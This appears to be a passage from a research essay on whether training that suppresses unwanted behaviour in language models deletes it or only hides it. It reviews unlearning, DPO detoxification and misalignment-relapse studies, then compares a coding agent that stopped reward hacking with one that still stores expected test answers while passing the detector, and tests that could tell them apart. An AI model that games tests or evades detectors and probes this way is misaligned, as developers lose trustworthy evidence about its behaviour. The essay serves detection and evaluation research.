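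Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a retraining test that should not teach the model the facts it is tested on. They divided the unlearned facts into groups that reveal almost nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. For knowledge from pretraining, this recovered at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried. Since the retraining facts give almost no help in guessing the test facts, most of the missing knowledge must still have been in the model.

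It is hard to keep the retraining questions independent of the test questions. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a model released before their test questions existed, so it had never seen the fictional authors in those questions. Fine-tuning it on questions about some of these authors still made it significantly better at questions about the others, evidently because the questions shared patterns that helped it answer. A retraining test with this flaw would indicate hidden knowledge in a model that had none.

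The opposite error is also possible. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), some models seemed to resist relearning only because unlearning had severely damaged their general behaviour.

#### The need for a comparison model

A fast return is, on its own, weak evidence that a behaviour was only hidden, because a model can learn some behaviours quickly from scratch, such as storing a few expected answers. Stronger evidence is that the behaviour returns faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

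Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this comparison under ideal conditions in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical in both languages. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random parameters to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Models with nearly identical outputs can therefore differ greatly in what they have retained, and testing their behaviour alone would not reveal the difference.

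Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, made models broadly misaligned by training them on bad data, retrained them on harmless data until their misalignment scores were back near the starting level, and then trained them on the bad data again. The longer the first round of bad training had lasted, the faster the misalignment came back.

Their explanation is that retraining can restore the overall rate of bad answers without restoring which bad answers the model would give. The leftover pattern of bad answers fits the bad data, so that data has a stronger effect the second time. They didn't measure this pattern directly in the language models, but the toy model supports the general idea. Its features never change, so two agents with identical scores for every behaviour would relearn cheating at the same speed, whatever their histories. A difference in speed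 therefore points to a change that those scores don't capture.

He and colleagues tested how well different ways of suppressing cheating last by training the suppressed models further, either on the original cheating examples or on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples. Their own method starts some practice attempts partway through a cheating answer, so that the model learns to recover. It usually resisted the return of cheating best. But when they retrained Qwen3-4B on a large number of cheating examples, simple fine-tuning on honest answers lasted longer, although it had left slightly more cheating at first (3.9 per cent against 1.6). The method that leaves the least cheating immediately after training is therefore not always the most durable.

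### Whether the feature is absent or inactive

Researchers can also look inside the model for the features behind the behaviour. Lee, Bai and colleagues did this for toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They identified sets of weights that promote toxic words when the model's internal state activates them. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer non-toxic text, which lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

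The training had barely changed the toxic weights. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the model's internal state away from the region that activates them. To confirm that the training had bypassed the toxic features without deleting them, Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic weight vectors easier to activate. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model's general performance didn't suffer.

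The toxic features survive DPO, but a follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), found that their reduced activity isn't the main reason the models became less toxic. The researchers took several models from before DPO and changed only the toxic neurons, setting them to their activity after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. A developer who tracks a handful of known features could therefore miss most of what training did.

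Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a network small enough to trace every contribution. It compresses 16 input features into four numbers and reconstructs them, and the researchers trained it to stop reporting one feature. When they let only the output stage change, the network stopped reporting the feature, but restoring a single parameter raised the AUC for detecting it from 0.50 to 0.82. When they also let the compression stage change, the feature's contribution shrank to about a hundredth of its size and restoring the parameter no longer helped. A linear probe then did little better than chance, though more flexible classifiers still detected traces of the feature. So the failure of one probe doesn't show that a feature is absent.

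Samanta and colleagues also show why such tests need negative examples. Another of their interventions made the silent output active again, but the output responded more strongly when the feature was absent. A developer who amplifies a suspected cheating feature and sees cheating hasn't shown that the agent retained a habit, because Nadaf found that amplifying the persona subspace made even an untouched model misbehave. Nadaf also edited the weights of a misaligned model, but its disposition remained. A better test is to compare the feature's activity with its level before the agent learned to cheat. Wang and colleagues did this after realigning GPT-4o with health advice. The toxic persona feature had become less active but was still above its original level, even though almost no misaligned answers remained.

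### The two agents compared

For the two coding agents, we assume that each test uses 300 runs and that the held-out judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest work. Before training, this judge caught 80 per cent of stored answers.

| Test | Agent that stopped | Agent that stores answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0 flags | 0 flags |
| Wrong value in the visible tests | 0 programs return it | 120 programs return it |
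| Held-out judge, if it still catches 80% | 15 flags | 105 flags |
| Held-out judge, if it now catches 10% | 15 flags | 21 flags |
| New probe | Can recognise other models' cheats | Can recognise the agent's own cheats |
| Shared cheating feature | Probably present, rarely active | Present and active in cheating runs |

The wrong value separates the agents clearly. The held-out judge separates them only if it has kept its catch rate, because chance could easily explain the difference between 15 and 21 flags. The new probe works on both agents, so it can't distinguish them. The activity of the shared feature should differ between the agents, but an old probe could give a low reading for both, since training may have shifted the second agent's activations.

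Retraining is unnecessary for the second agent, which already cheats, but it can help show whether the first has lost the tendency. The developer would briefly reward stored answers in a copy of the first agent and in a comparison agent that had never had a loophole to exploit. If cheating becomes common after 50 training steps in both, the developer has found no trace of the old habit. If it takes 50 steps in the comparison agent but only 10 in the penalised one, the penalty only suppressed the habit.
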